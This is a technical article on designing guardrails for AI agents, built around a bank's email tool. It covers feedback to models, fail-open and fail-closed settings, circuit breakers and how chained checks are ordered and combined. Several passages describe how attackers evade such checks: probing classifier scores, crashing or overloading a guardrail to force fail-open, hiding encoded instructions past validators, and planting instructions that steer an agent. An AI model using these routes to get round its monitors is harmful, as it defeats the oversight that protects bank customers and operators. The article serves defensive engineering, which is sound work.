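The agent can use feedback only if the host puts it where the model will read it. MCP once had this problem with ordinary input errors. A server could report an invalid argument as a protocol error, which the application handles, or as a failed tool result, which goes to the model. In a 2025 proposal, *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors*, fredericbarthelet describes a flight-booking tool that rejects past dates. The model sends a date in 2024, the application receives "Invalid params", and the model tries again without learning what was wrong. According to the proposal, Cursor typically repeated such a request three times.

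The accepted change moves these errors into the tool's result. The model now receives "Dates must be in the future" and the current date, so it can pick a valid date. The proposal includes no measurements, but the bank's host should also return C's feedback as a failed result from `send_email`.

Claude Code has separate channels for different readers. According to Anthropic, when a hook blocks a tool call with exit code 2, the model receives the hook's error output as the tool's error. A separate field, `systemMessage`, holds text for the user. If the hook succeeds, what it prints usually goes to a debug log. Anthropic warns that some events discard the message for the user or deliver it elsewhere, so a plug-in author should test that each message arrives.

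### Reasons that leak

A reason can repeat the secret that the guardrail found. If A logs "masked account number 40718826", the number moves from the email to the log, where the bank may keep it for years. SHAFT's *Record Class McpCodeGuardrailViolation*, from a small open-source project that checks code, includes a "safe" message, a line number and a short excerpt of the source. The excerpt helps a developer, but if the violation is a password in the code, the excerpt probably contains it.

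An evidence location avoids this, but it doesn't show whether two blocks involve the same account. A plain hash, which turns each value into a fixed fingerprint, wouldn't protect the number, because there are only 100 million eight-digit numbers and an ordinary computer can quickly hash them all to find the match. A keyed hash is safer because nobody can compute the fingerprints without the bank's secret key.

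Secrets can also arrive in text from other services. One of LiteLLM's sample scripts passes an outside moderation service's reason to `block()`. A sample in IBM's *Plugin Framework* copies an outside service's whole reply into the violation's details. If the service fails, the sample copies the exception text, which could include an internal web address, into the description. LiteLLM removes sensitive fields from structured findings before returning them, but this can't remove an account number from the middle of a sentence.

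The host should therefore not pass outside text to customers or agents, and should write its own message for each reason code. It shouldn't quote the payload in feedback either. If an attacker had written instructions in the recipient field and C's feedback repeated them, the model would read them in a message from the bank's own software.

IBM's sample configuration for an audit logger leaves out payloads for privacy, so an auditor can't look up the evidence. The bank could keep payloads in a separate store under the same trace identifier, give fewer people access to it than to the log, and delete the payloads sooner.

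A detailed reason can also reveal how to get around the rule. In IBM's example of a blocked file path, the violation details include the two folders that the plug-in allows, and an attacker who received them would know which paths to try next. IBM's *Plugin Framework Specification* has the gateway return violation details to the client, although the client in its worked example receives only "Access Denied".

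Scores are even more useful to an attacker. Suppose B gives a message a score of 0.83 and blocks it. The attacker changes one word and gets 0.81, then changes another and gets 0.79, which is below the limit. Without the scores, he wouldn't know that the first change had helped.

Sending the details only to the agent doesn't solve this, because a hidden instruction in a document may be controlling the agent. Claude Code puts the hook's command into the error the model receives. If that command names a script, an agent that can read files may be able to open the script and read the rules.

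Some rules are safe to disclose in full. If the bank limits attachments to 10 MB, the agent should receive the limit, because knowing it only helps the agent comply. Knowing B's threshold or C's list could also help an attacker get around the check. C's feedback can name the field at fault without suggesting an address, and a limit on attempts stops an attacker from testing thousands of addresses.

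### When a language model explains its own verdict

The line of C's code that returns a block also sets the reason code, so the two match unless the code has a bug. D is a language model that writes both a verdict and an explanation, and the explanation may not describe what led to the verdict. If D writes the verdict first, the explanation can't have influenced it. Asking for the explanation first means it can influence the verdict, but something the explanation leaves out may still have decided the result.

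Suppose D blocks the fee summary and explains that the customer didn't ask for an email to this recipient. The author can test the explanation by changing one detail at a time and running each version 20 times, since a model's answers vary. The results might look like this:

| Version of the call | Blocks in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 19 |
| Recipient changed to the address in the customer's request | 18 |
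| Recipient unchanged, "urgent" removed from the subject | 2 |

In this invented result, the word "urgent" caused most of the blocks, and the explanation didn't mention it. An agent that followed the explanation would correct the recipient and get blocked again. An operator would look for a fault in how D compares addresses, and an auditor would record the wrong cause.

This test can expose a wrong explanation, but it can't prove that the next one will be right. A fixed list of reason codes makes D's blocks easier to count, but D can still choose the wrong code. The bank should store D's explanation in a separate field, marked as written by a model, and use it as a lead for investigation rather than as the recorded cause.

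### Does feedback help agents finish their tasks?

Two benchmarks from 2026 tested guardrails that return feedback and let the agent try again. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 580 scenarios in areas such as customer service, email and finance, with simulated tool replies. In 182 of them, something goes wrong, such as missing data or a malicious instruction in a tool's reply. A run counts as correct only if both the final answer and the sequence of tool calls are right.

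The researchers run three checks before each tool step, for invalid arguments, missing calls and unnecessary calls. A check can pass the call, block it or return corrective feedback, such as "Missing required parameter user_id". The host combines all feedback into one message, and the agent revises its plan. If the call still fails after two retries, the host blocks it and alerts a person, who receives the full history and all the feedback.

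Without the guardrails, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 429 scenarios and failed in 151. The guardrails turned 30 of the failures into successes and wrongly blocked two of the successes, which raised the success rate from 74.0% to 78.8%. Across six models, the guardrails raised the success rate by 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points. Safety instructions in the system prompt were less effective for every model, with effects from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 5.5.

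The feedback probably helped agents finish tasks, but some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. Naik and colleagues compared the guardrails with no defence and with extra instructions, but not with a bare refusal that allowed the same two retries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the scenarios, powered all three guardrails and scored the results, so the guardrails and the scoring may apply the same standard for a correct run. However, human annotators agreed with its scoring in 56 of 60 sampled cases.

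*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) reports much less encouraging results. The study tested a desktop computer agent on 45 tasks in which the obvious shortcut does damage. In one, the user asks the agent to clear her YouTube history, but the browser also holds other history that the agent should leave alone. The guardrail receives the request, the current screen and the proposed action, and classifies the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. If it blocks the action, the agent receives brief feedback and proposes another. After three rejected proposals in the same situation, the run ends and counts as a failure.

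| Outcome of the 45 tasks | Without the guardrail | With the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 (62.2%) | 28 (62.2%) |
| Completed unsafely | 17 (37.8%) | 15 (33.3%) |
| Ended after three rejected proposals | Not applicable | 2 (4.4%) |

Only one task changed from unsafe to safe, possibly because of the feedback. The guardrail also stopped one unsafe run and one run that had been safe without it. With so few changes, chance could explain the difference.

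Feedback can't help with a problem the guardrail doesn't detect. In a separate test of single actions, the same guardrail, which used Gemini 3 Pro Preview, classified 79.9% of 324 actions correctly, but only half of the 58 that came from the modified tasks. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan scored only the classification in that test, so a correct block with a misleading explanation would have counted as correct.

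The two studies involved different kinds of mistakes, which may explain much of the difference between them. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5's most common failure was leaving out a required tool call, which an agent can fix once it knows the call is missing. In the second, the guardrail had to predict a side effect from what was on the screen. C's feedback about a misspelled address resembles the first case, while D's judgement of whether an email fits the request may be closer to the second.

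The bank could start with two retries, as both studies did, and log each attempt's number under the same trace identifier. Operators could then count how often a second attempt succeeds for each reason code. If agents rarely resolve a `recipient_not_allowed` block themselves, the host can skip the retries for that code and ask the customer to check the address.

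## Deciding what happens when a guardrail itself fails

Guardrail B, the bank's classifier, runs on another company's servers. On some calls the service will be down, respond too slowly, or return something the host can't parse. Each of these is a guardrail error, a run that produces no valid verdict. The error gives the host no new information about the payload, but the host still has to stop the payload (failing closed) or let it through (failing open).

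### An error is not a verdict

| Error | What the host observes | Would a second attempt help? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachable | A refused connection, or no route to the service | Seldom within the same request |
| Timed out | No answer by the deadline | Often, if the delay was brief |
| Crashed | An exception, or HTTP status 500 | Only if the payload didn't cause the crash |
| Malformed answer | A reply that doesn't fit the verdict schema | Seldom, since the fault is usually in the code |
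| Over quota | HTTP status 429, "too many requests" | After a pause |
| Incomplete | A reply that a required input was missing | No |

Arcjet's *Agent guards testing and reference* lists the status `INCOMPLETE` for the last of these and `NOT_CONFIGURED` for an action whose label matches no published policy. If a developer mistypes the label, the action gets `NOT_CONFIGURED` and the policy never runs.

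"Over quota" is a guardrail error if the bank has used up its allowance with B's vendor. If a customer has sent more emails than the bank permits, the rate-limiting guardrail is working correctly and its refusal is a verdict. *Unavailability Handling*, a guide to the rate-limiting library zae-limiter, makes the same distinction. The operator's failure setting applies when the library's database is unavailable, but a customer who exceeds the limit is always refused.

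Code that mixes up errors and verdicts can switch a guardrail off without anyone noticing. The LiteLLM sample that returns `allow()` when its moderation service fails at least has a comment to warn the author. Another sample does the same without a comment. In outline:

```python
result = await http_post(SERVICE, body={"texts": texts})
if result["success"] and result["body"].get("flagged"):
    return block("Flagged")
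return allow()
```

The last line runs both when the service finds nothing wrong and when it returns an error. This hides a fail-open choice inside the plug-in, where the operator can't override it. LiteLLM also fails the request if the script takes longer than ten seconds, so the script fails open when the service returns an error immediately but fails closed when the service hangs.

The script could also fail open permanently. By default, LiteLLM doesn't let these scripts connect to private network addresses, and it reports a refused address as an unsuccessful call instead of raising an exception. If the bank moved its moderation service to an internal address without adding that address to the permitted list, the script would allow every message from then on.

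In 2025, Anthropic documented exit code 2 from a Claude Code hook as a block and any other error code as a "non-blocking error", after which execution continues. A Python script normally exits with code 1 when it crashes, so a bug that crashed a security hook would have let the action proceed. Newer versions have an `onFailure` setting for this case.

*GPT-4 content_filter_error*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, describes what looks like a guardrail failing in production. Users report responses that came back with an error from the content filter. One response has 1,192 tokens of output and an empty record of the filter's findings on the prompt. A participant pointed out that the error message seems to mean no filtering took place. These are users' reports, without an official explanation, but an application that checked only for a "harmful" label would have treated those responses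 as clean.

A pipeline can also make the opposite mistake and treat a verdict as an error. Some organisations run a policy check on what their staff send to Claude Code. Anthropic says that before version 2.1.239, Claude Code could resend a request that this check had denied, sometimes to a different model, before showing the user the denial. It no longer resends these requests, because the denial is about the content, not the model.

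The host should therefore record errors as a separate outcome, along with what it did about them:

```json
{
  "guardrail": "classifier",
  "outcome": "error",
  "error": "timed_out",
  "attempts": 2,
  "waited_ms": 10000,
  "failure_setting": "fail_open",
  "action": "continued",
  "trace": "t-58"
}
```

If the host logged this as "allow", an hour-long outage of B would look like an hour without harmful messages. If it logged a "block", a slow network would look like an attack, and the agent might rewrite an email that had nothing wrong with it. After a guardrail error, the agent should learn that the check is unavailable and whether to try again. Arcjet's refusals have fields for this, including the number of seconds to wait.

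### Arguments for failing closed and failing open

PolicyLayer, which sells controls for agents, argues in *What is Fail-Closed?* that guardrails should fail closed because a wrongful refusal almost always does less harm than a wrongful approval. If an agent can't finish a task, a person can step in, but it may be impossible to reverse a payment or recover a deleted file.

The best arguments for failing open come from people who run large systems. Kubernetes calls outside services, known as admission webhooks, before it stores a change. iximiuz Labs' *Kubelings*, a training course, advises letting most of these webhooks fail open, because an unchecked change during a rare outage does less damage than a freeze on all changes. It makes an exception if the operator can prove that the webhook is more reliable than whatever it guards.

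The course describes how failing closed can make an outage permanent. If a webhook that must approve every change goes down, operators can't restart it, because the restart requires a change that the webhook must approve. Cisco warns that a single failed webhook request can prevent Kubernetes components from starting, and that the failure can spread until the whole cluster is down. The bank would have a similar problem if it sent alerts about an outage of guardrail C through `send_email` and C had to approve every email, because nobody would receive the alerts. Alerts about a guardrail and the tools for repairing it need a route that doesn't depend on that guardrail.

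AegisAgent's *Fail-closed behavior guide*, from a small project, bases the choice on the action. Actions that are high-risk or change data fail closed, and only low-risk reads may continue without a check. This is a good starting point for the bank, where the fee lookup could continue but `send_email` could not. However, the rule would wrongly block a tool that freezes a stolen card, because freezing a card changes data, and the thief could then keep using it.

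The choice also depends on the checkpoint. If B fails after `send_email` has run, failing closed can't recall the email. It only hides the result, and an agent that sees only an error may send the email again. The host should tell the agent that the tool ran and that it has withheld the result. After a model call, failing closed wastes an answer the bank has already paid for. Each guardrail should therefore have a separate setting at each checkpoint, so that B can fail open on chat messages and closed on emails.

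### How current hosts configure failure

LiteLLM has two settings for remote guardrails. `unreachable_fallback` covers only a service that the gateway can't reach, while `fail_on_error` covers every kind of guardrail error. Both fail closed by default. The table shows what happens to a request with the defaults, and after changing one setting at a time:

| What the guardrail returns | Defaults | `unreachable_fallback: fail_open` | `fail_on_error: false` |
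|---|---|---|---|
| A valid `BLOCKED` | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Nothing (network error or timeout) | Stopped | Continues | Continues |
| HTTP 502, 503 or 504 | Stopped | Continues | Continues |
| HTTP 500 or 429 | Stopped | Stopped | Continues |
| A malformed answer | Stopped | Stopped | Continues |

The middle setting is a sensible compromise, because the message is more likely to cause some of these errors than others. A 503 usually comes from a load balancer that can't find a working copy of the service, regardless of the message's content. A 500 more often means that the guardrail received the message and crashed on it. If an attacker finds wording that crashes the guardrail, a host that ignores every error will let that wording through each time. LiteLLM calls `fail_on_error: false` "a complete bypass on failure" and advises against it for any guardrail used as a hard security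 boundary. Timeouts are harder to classify, because a very long message can also cause one.

DefenseClaw, Cisco's software for checking coding agents, also has two main settings, but it groups failures differently. According to Cisco's *Fail modes*, one setting covers an unreachable gateway or any status of 500 or above, and the other covers malformed answers and statuses in the 400s. Both fail open by default, because Cisco considers disabling a developer's tools during a restart worse than missing a few checks. For strict single-customer deployments, Cisco recommends failing closed only on the second group. A message that crashed the gateway and produced a 500 would then get through, though LiteLLM's middle setting would stop it. Cisco recommends failing closed on both groups only for regulated systems that several customers share, and adds that someone should get an alert as soon as the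 gateway goes down.

Arcjet has opposite defaults for its two ways of running a check. A direct call to its client fails open and returns `ALLOW` with an error. Developers must call a second function, `hasFailedOpen()`, to learn that the check did not complete, and code that looks only for `DENY` will miss the failure. The wrappers that Arcjet puts around tools fail closed unless the developer sets `onGuardError` to "allow". Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard* states that a real `DENY` blocks under either setting. It also tells Python developers not to signal a denial by raising an exception, because OpenAI's toolkit may halt the run or swallow the exception.

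Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* and agentgateway's *About MCP guardrails* each describe a single setting that defaults to failing closed. The interceptor proposal for the Model Context Protocol gives each interceptor its own `failOpen` setting. MCP Hangar has only one such setting for the whole agent and lists per-interceptor settings among the features it still has to add.

| Host | Setting | Default on an error | Alternative |
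|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | `unreachable_fallback`, `fail_on_error` | Stop | Continue on some errors or on all |
| MCP proposal | `failOpen` | Stop, if an omitted value counts as false | Continue |
| IBM's ContextForge | `mode` | Stop (`enforce`) | Continue (`enforce_ignore_error`, `permissive`) |
| Arcjet's tool wrapper | `onGuardError` | Stop | Continue |
| Kubernetes | `failurePolicy` | Stop (`Fail`) | Continue (`Ignore`) |
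| agentgateway | `failureMode` | Stop | Continue |
| Cisco's DefenseClaw | Two settings | Continue | Stop on some errors or on all |

In ContextForge's `enforce_ignore_error` mode, a plug-in still blocks the violations it finds, while in `permissive` mode it only logs them. `enforce_ignore_error` is the better choice for an operator who wants the pipeline to keep running when a plug-in fails, because `permissive` also turns off enforcement when the plug-in is working.

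Some settings don't do what their names suggest. DefenseClaw's configuration still has an older field, `fail_mode`, set to "closed", but its hook scripts never read it, so an operator could see "closed" while the hooks fail open. ContextForge's global setting `fail_on_plugin_error` defaults to continuing after errors, although each plug-in's default mode is to block on them. The bank should test what happens when a guardrail fails under its chosen settings, and its own host should refuse to start if the configuration contains a failure setting that the host doesn't use.

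### Deadlines and retries

A check that misses its deadline counts as an error. Suppose 99% of B's answers arrive within 300 ms and 99.9% within 800 ms. With a deadline of 300 ms, B fails on 10,000 of every million calls. With a deadline of 800 ms, it fails on 1,000, but customers wait up to half a second longer.

Default deadlines vary widely. Arcjet's is two seconds, while ContextForge's plug-ins and LiteLLM's scripts have 30 seconds. Kubernetes recommends short deadlines because a webhook should normally respond in milliseconds. SysEleven, a hosting company, advises shortening the deadline especially when a webhook fails open. If B fails open after a 30-second deadline, a bank customer could wait half a minute and then get an unchecked answer.

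The check's deadline also has to fit within any time limit that surrounds it. In Arcjet's JavaScript wrapper, the tool's time limit also covers the check. If `send_email` has a three-second limit and the check takes two seconds, only one second remains to send the email.

If a retry gets the full deadline again, the longest wait is:

> timeout × (retries + 1)

With a five-second timeout, the customer may wait ten seconds if there is one retry, or 30 seconds if there are five, the most LiteLLM permits. Any pause between attempts adds to the wait. A host can keep retries from multiplying the wait by setting one deadline for the whole check and giving each retry whatever time is left.

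LiteLLM retries a check only if it has connected and the check then times out or the connection is reset or dropped. It doesn't retry HTTP errors. It also doesn't retry refused connections, because a service that refuses connections rarely recovers within the same request.

Retries work well against random faults. If B times out on one call in 1,000 and each attempt is independent, both attempts fail on only one call in a million. During an outage the attempts aren't independent, and the second fails for the same reason as the first. If B is overloaded, retries make the problem worse. At a million calls a day, or about 12 a second, retrying every call once raises the load to about 24 a second.

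A check must also be safe to call twice, because if the connection breaks, the host can't determine whether the guardrail finished, and a retry may repeat the work. A classifier keeps no state between calls, so a second call does no harm. But a guardrail that limits customers to ten emails a day might count the same email twice, and one that returns `ask` might send the customer two questions. The host can prevent both by giving each check an identifier and reusing it on the retry, if the guardrail stores recent identifiers and returns its earlier answer.

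A retry should repeat only the check. Claude Code automatically retries many failed model calls, but not after the model has completed a tool call, because a retry could run the same tool twice. In the bank's case, if B fails while checking the result of `send_email`, the host should send B the same result again without rerunning the tool.

The host also needs a rule for verdicts that arrive after the timeout. Suppose the host stops waiting for B after 800 ms, fails open and sends the email, and B's "block" arrives 100 ms later. The host can't undo the email, but it should log the verdict and alert an operator. The bank can also use these late blocks to estimate how much harm its fail-open setting lets through.

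### What the choice costs

Suppose B checks 1,000,000 calls a day and fails on 0.1% of them. The bank then has 1,000 refusals a day if B fails closed, or 1,000 unchecked calls if B fails open. Let *h* be the share of harmful calls among those 1,000, *R* the cost of refusing a harmless call, and *H* the cost of letting a harmful one through:

> Cost of failing closed = 1,000 × (1 − h) × R
>
> Cost of failing open = 1,000 × h × H

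B's accuracy doesn't appear in either line, because failing closed stops every call and failing open stops none. The two costs are equal when h = R / (R + H). If a refusal costs the bank $2 in staff time and lost goodwill, and a harmful message costs $500, the break-even value of h is 2 / 502, or about 0.4%.

| Harmful share of the 1,000 calls | Failing closed | Failing open |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $2,000 | $50 |
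| 0.1% | $1,998 | $500 |
| 0.4% | $1,992 | $2,000 |
| 1% | $1,980 | $5,000 |

So B should probably fail open for an ordinary support chat, where few messages are harmful. For a tool that transfers money, a harmful call might cost $50,000, which lowers the break-even point to one harmful call in 25,000. That tool's checks should fail closed unless fraud is rarer than that.

The bank won't know these costs precisely, and *H* in particular could be wrong by a factor of ten. The calculation is most useful when the answer stays the same across all plausible values. An average also doesn't show the worst case, and a bank might reasonably accept more refusals to avoid a small chance of a loss it couldn't survive.

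### When errors cluster or an attacker causes them

Here *h* is the harmful share of the calls on which B fails. The calculation so far assumes that B fails at random, which would make *h* equal to the harmful share of all traffic. If the failures aren't random, *h* can be much higher.

Suppose 0.1% of all calls are harmful, and B fails on 0.1% of harmless calls but on 2% of harmful ones, perhaps because attackers write long, strange messages that take longer to classify:

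| | Calls a day | Calls on which B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 999,000 | 999 |
| Harmful | 1,000 | 20 |

B now fails on 1,019 calls instead of 1,000, a difference no operator would notice, but the harmful share of those calls has risen from 0.1% to about 2%. Failing open now costs $10,000 a day and failing closed still costs $1,998, so failing closed has become the better choice.

An attacker may also cause errors on purpose by sending a message too long for the guardrail, flooding the service until the bank exceeds its quota, or looking for input that crashes it. Arcjet's service rejects requests above 1 MiB, and a direct call would then fail open, so Arcjet's software drops surplus metadata before a request gets that large. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier judges the agent's actions. Anthropic lists one error for a conversation that has outgrown the classifier's context window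 and another for an action that Claude Code blocks for safety because it could not evaluate it. Long inputs are easy to produce, so a fail-open setting should never apply to them. The host can measure the payload before the check and refuse anything too long.

The effect of guardrail errors also depends on whether they are spread out or concentrated in an outage. An error rate of 0.1% could mean one failed call every minute and a half, or a single 86-second outage in which every call fails. If the bank fails closed during such an outage, it refuses 1,000 customers at about the same time. Many will succeed two minutes later, so each refusal does less harm, but a longer outage could overwhelm the call centre.

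If the bank fails open, an attacker who notices the outage can send harmful calls until it ends. Suppose he sends 500 in those 86 seconds, on top of the one the bank would expect. At $500 each, failing open costs $250,500, while failing closed still costs $1,998 for the 999 harmless calls. He can only exploit the outage if he knows about it, so the host shouldn't announce it. A customer should get the same general message whether a guardrail has failed or refused her request.

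This suggests a limit on failing open. The bank could let up to 20 unchecked calls through in any ten minutes and fail closed after that. Random errors, which occur about seven times in ten minutes, would rarely reach the limit. In an outage, the host would reach it in about two seconds.

### Circuit breakers and backup checks

During an outage, a host that waits for every timeout makes each customer wait for nothing. A circuit breaker is a piece of code that stops calling a service after repeated failures. The name comes from electrical switches, so "closed" means that calls flow normally and "open" means that they don't, which has nothing to do with failing open or closed. cdot65's *Circuit Breaker*, the documentation for an open-source connector to a scanning service called AIRS, describes three states:

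1. **Closed.** The connector sends every request to the service and counts consecutive failures.
2. **Open.** After five failures in a row, the connector stops calling the service for 60 seconds.
3. **Half-open.** The connector then sends one request as a test. If it succeeds, the circuit closes, and if it fails, the circuit opens again.

While the circuit is open, the connector returns "allow" without a verdict from the scanning service, so the breaker is in effect a fail-open setting. cdot65 also documents hooks for the same service that fail closed by default. If a host combined the two designs, it would block the first five calls of an outage and then let nearly everything through. At a million calls a day, an hour's outage would leave about 41,600 calls unchecked. When traffic is low, an attacker who could crash the service five times in a row would get a minute without checks.

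While a breaker's circuit is open, the host can instead apply whatever failure setting the operator has chosen for that checkpoint. If the setting is to fail closed, the customer gets a refusal at once rather than after ten seconds, and retries stop adding load to the failing service.

The host can also run a simpler check when the main one fails. Suppose the bank keeps a local list of phrases that catches 80% of harmful messages and wrongly refuses 2% of harmless ones. If 1% of the 1,000 failed calls are harmful, the list misses two, which costs $1,000 in total, and refuses about 20 harmless calls, which costs another $40. The total of $1,040 is well below the $1,980 for failing closed and the $5,000 for failing open.

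A backup only helps if it doesn't fail along with the main check. A second classifier from the same vendor would probably go down in the same outage. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules that deny an action or require confirmation run before the classifier, so they don't need its verdict.

Kubernetes similarly advises operators to let mutators fail open and have a validator check the final result. For the bank, the validator would be a separate check for eight-digit numbers just before the email leaves. If redactor A is down, emails without an account number can still go out, and the validator stops only those that contain a full number.

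## Combining several guardrails in one chain

Before `send_email` runs, the bank's host calls redactor A, classifier B, recipient check C and language model D, which compares the email with the customer's request. The host needs an order for these calls and a rule for combining the four verdicts into one decision. The order affects speed and determines which version of the email each guardrail receives, including the guardrail that another company runs.

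### Mutators in sequence, validators in parallel

Suppose the bank adds a mutator T that puts emails into house style. If the host calls A and T at the same time, both start from the original text:

```
original:   Fees on account 40718826 came to 31.50.
A returns:  Fees on account ****8826 came to 31.50.
T returns:  Charges on account 40718826 came to 31.50.
```

If the host applies A's version and then T's, the full account number is back. If T runs after A and receives A's output, both changes survive. If the guardrails returned spans instead of whole texts, the host could merge parallel edits to different places, but it would still need a rule for overlapping edits, so running mutators one after another is simpler.

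Validators return no payload, so any number of them can check the same text at once. The Go package *chain*, from the interceptor project for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), runs all validators in parallel. It sorts mutators by their declared priority numbers and passes each one's output to the next. It breaks ties alphabetically by name, so renaming a mutator can change the order of two edits. Giving each mutator a unique number avoids this.

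IBM's gateway also sorts plug-ins by a priority number, but it runs validators in sequence too, because IBM has not yet implemented parallel execution for plug-ins of equal priority. One of its sample configurations shows how the order of edits changes the result. It replaces "crap" with "crud", and "crud" with "yikes". Applying the rules in that order turns "crap" into "yikes", while the opposite order turns it into "crud".

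The execution model that Degiorgio and Chan presented for MCP requires mutations to be atomic, which normally means that each applies completely or not at all. A host can easily break this rule by accident. If it gives guardrail A the original email object and A crashes after masking one of two account numbers, the next guardrail receives a half-masked email. The host should give each mutator a copy and replace the payload only after the mutator returns a valid verdict.

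### Modify first or validate first?

The MCP proposal answers this differently for the two sides of a trust boundary, the line between systems that trust each other and everything outside:

| Design | Order |
|---|---|
| MCP, sending data | Modify, validate, send |
| MCP, receiving data | Validate, modify, process |
| Kubernetes, receiving a change | Modify, validate, store |

When a sender runs mutators before validators, the validators check exactly what leaves. A receiver runs validators first to keep hostile or malformed data away from the mutators, which have to parse and rewrite it. The *chain* package uses the receiving order for requests that reach a server and the sending order for the server's responses.

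A Kubernetes server also receives requests from outside, yet it modifies before it validates. Kubernetes (2018) explains that validation comes after all mutators so that the object can't change again. Its example is PodNodeSelector, a plug-in that restricts the machines on which a team's programs may run. The plug-in runs in both phases, so if a later mutator changes the choice of machine, the plug-in's second run rejects the object.

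MCP's receiving order has no such second run. Suppose the bank's agent receives a document encoded to look like random letters. B finds nothing harmful in it, and a mutator then decodes it for the model. The model receives decoded instructions that no guardrail has checked.

IBM's sample configuration could develop the same gap. Its deny-list, which blocks "innovative", "groundbreaking" and "revolutionary", runs before the word replacer. The sample's own replacements don't cause this problem, but if an operator added a rule that changed "new" to "innovative", the blocked word would get past the deny-list.

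Validating first can also expose private data, because validators receive the text before any mutator has masked it. If the bank used the receiving order for the result of the fee lookup, B's provider would get the account number before A masked it.

Some validators need the original, such as the check that counts account numbers to catch a leak of the customer database. A host should therefore let operators place validators on either side of the mutators. The bank could run the count locally, then A, and then B, C and D on the masked email. Developers who add MCP support to an existing product also have to check the order it already uses. MCP Hangar, for instance, still lists this as something to verify.

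### When to run a check again

A verdict covers only the payload that the guardrail received. The host can enforce this by storing a hash of the payload with each verdict and comparing it with the hash of the final payload before the tool runs. If the hashes differ, that guardrail approved a different email from the one the tool is about to send.

The host doesn't have to repeat every check after every edit. C reads only the recipient, so its verdict still holds if a mutator changes the body. To detect which verdicts still hold, the host needs a hash of the fields each guardrail reads instead of one hash for the whole payload. D reads everything, and running it again takes another 600 ms, so it is better to finish all edits before D starts. A person's approval covers only one version of the payload, so T must run before the host asks the customer for approval.

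Mutators sometimes need a second run too. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* describes a mutator that sets a download policy on every container in an object. If a later mutator adds another container, that container lacks the policy. Developers can ask Kubernetes to call a mutator again if another plug-in changes the object afterwards. Kubernetes doesn't guarantee that it will make exactly one extra call, or that it will call the mutator again if the extra call leads to further changes.

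Guaranteeing to rerun the guardrails until nothing changes would be dangerous, because the calls might never end. Suppose T changes "fees" to "charges", and a mutator from the legal department changes "charges" to "fees". Each is idempotent by itself, but together they would change the word back and forth forever. The bank could allow one extra round and treat an email that is still changing after that as a guardrail error.

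To find such a pair, an operator needs a record of every edit. Kubernetes can log the round and position of each mutator call, whether it changed the object, and the patch.

In a chain, a guardrail that keeps its own records may record an action that a later guardrail changes or blocks. The Kubernetes documentation warns that a later plug-in may alter an object, or that the server may never store it. A rate limiter at the bank that counts an email when it returns "allow" will also count emails that D then blocks. It should count each email only after `send_email` has run.

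### Stopping at the first block or collecting every verdict

In OpenAI's agent toolkit, a tool guardrail that returns "allow" passes the call on to the next guardrail, while a rejection skips the tool immediately. Stopping early saves time and money. If C blocks an email 15 ms after the chain starts, the bank doesn't need to pay to run D.

The disadvantage is that the agent learns about only one problem at a time. Suppose an email has a misspelled recipient and an insulting sentence. If the host stops at C's block, the agent corrects the address, and B then blocks the second version. With a limit of two retries, the agent has used one before it learns about the insult. A host that collects all verdicts can report both problems together, as the host in *Guardian Agent Bench* did.

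Stopping early also distorts the bank's statistics. If C blocks 100 emails before D checks them, the log won't show that D would have blocked 60 of them too, and an operator might conclude that D is hardly needed. The bank could still stop early in normal use but run the full chain on a small sample of blocked emails.

With parallel validators, the host can act on the first block and still wait briefly for others that are about to arrive. Because several validators may fail at once, the result record in *chain* lists the points at which the chain stopped, with a reason for each.

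### Letting the strictest verdict win

Once the host has several verdicts, the usual rule is to apply the most restrictive one. Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, use this rule in a guardrail framework from Oracle. Their scale has four decisions:

> block > confirmation > reflection > allow

Confirmation holds the action until the user approves it, like `ask` in the bank's interface. Reflection lets the action proceed but gives the agent feedback so it can correct itself. Each guardrail reports only whether it found a violation and why, and the application's configuration maps the violation to one of the four decisions. The same verdicts always give the same result because the host doesn't take a majority vote or ask another model to settle disagreements. If several guardrails tie for the strictest decision, the host joins their reasons and keeps the rest as metadata.

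A scale like this has no place for errors. XACML, a standard for access-control policies from the industry consortium OASIS, has dealt with them for years. A policy in XACML evaluates to "Permit", "Deny", "NotApplicable" if it doesn't concern the request, or "Indeterminate" if the evaluation failed. The administrator then chooses a combining algorithm. Three of the best known are:

- **Deny-overrides.** One Deny decides the result, whatever the other policies return.
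- **Permit-overrides.** One Permit decides it.
- **First-applicable.** The policies run in order, and the first Permit or Deny decides. An error on the way stops the evaluation with Indeterminate.

For the bank's three validators, run in the order B, C, D, they could give these results:

| B | C | D | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides | First-applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Deny | Permit | Deny | Permit | Permit |
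| Permit | Permit | Error | Indeterminate | Permit | Permit |
| NotApplicable | Deny | Error | Deny | Indeterminate | Deny |

Under deny-overrides, D's error matters only if neither C nor any other guardrail has refused the email, which is the behaviour a chain of guardrails needs. XACML 3.0 also records what a failed policy could have returned. If the policy could only have permitted the request, its failure doesn't change a Permit from another policy. Similarly, an error in a guardrail that can only flag emails never has to stop an email.

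The program that enforces the result still has to act on Indeterminate. XACML describes a deny-biased version, which refuses a request unless the result is Permit, and a permit-biased version, which allows it unless the result is Deny. These correspond to failing closed and failing open, but each is a single setting for the combined result. The bank wants a separate setting for each guardrail, so its host has to apply those settings before it combines the guardrails' results.

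Permit-overrides is unsuitable for ordinary guardrails because a guardrail's "allow" means much less than Permit and is closer to NotApplicable. B's "allow" means only that B found no harmful content, so it shouldn't cancel C's block.

Real exemptions need a separate mechanism that names the guardrail to skip. In a Kubernetes sample, users with a special "breakglass" permission can skip one specific check, but all the others still apply. Similarly, MAS-Guard's "always allow" list lets listed pairs of agents communicate, but the host still checks what they send, and an entry on the "always block" list takes precedence.

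With these distinctions, the bank's host can combine verdicts as follows:

1. If any guardrail returned a valid `block`, stop the email and pass on the feedback from every block.
2. Otherwise, if any guardrail that fails closed had an error, stop the email and report that a check is unavailable.
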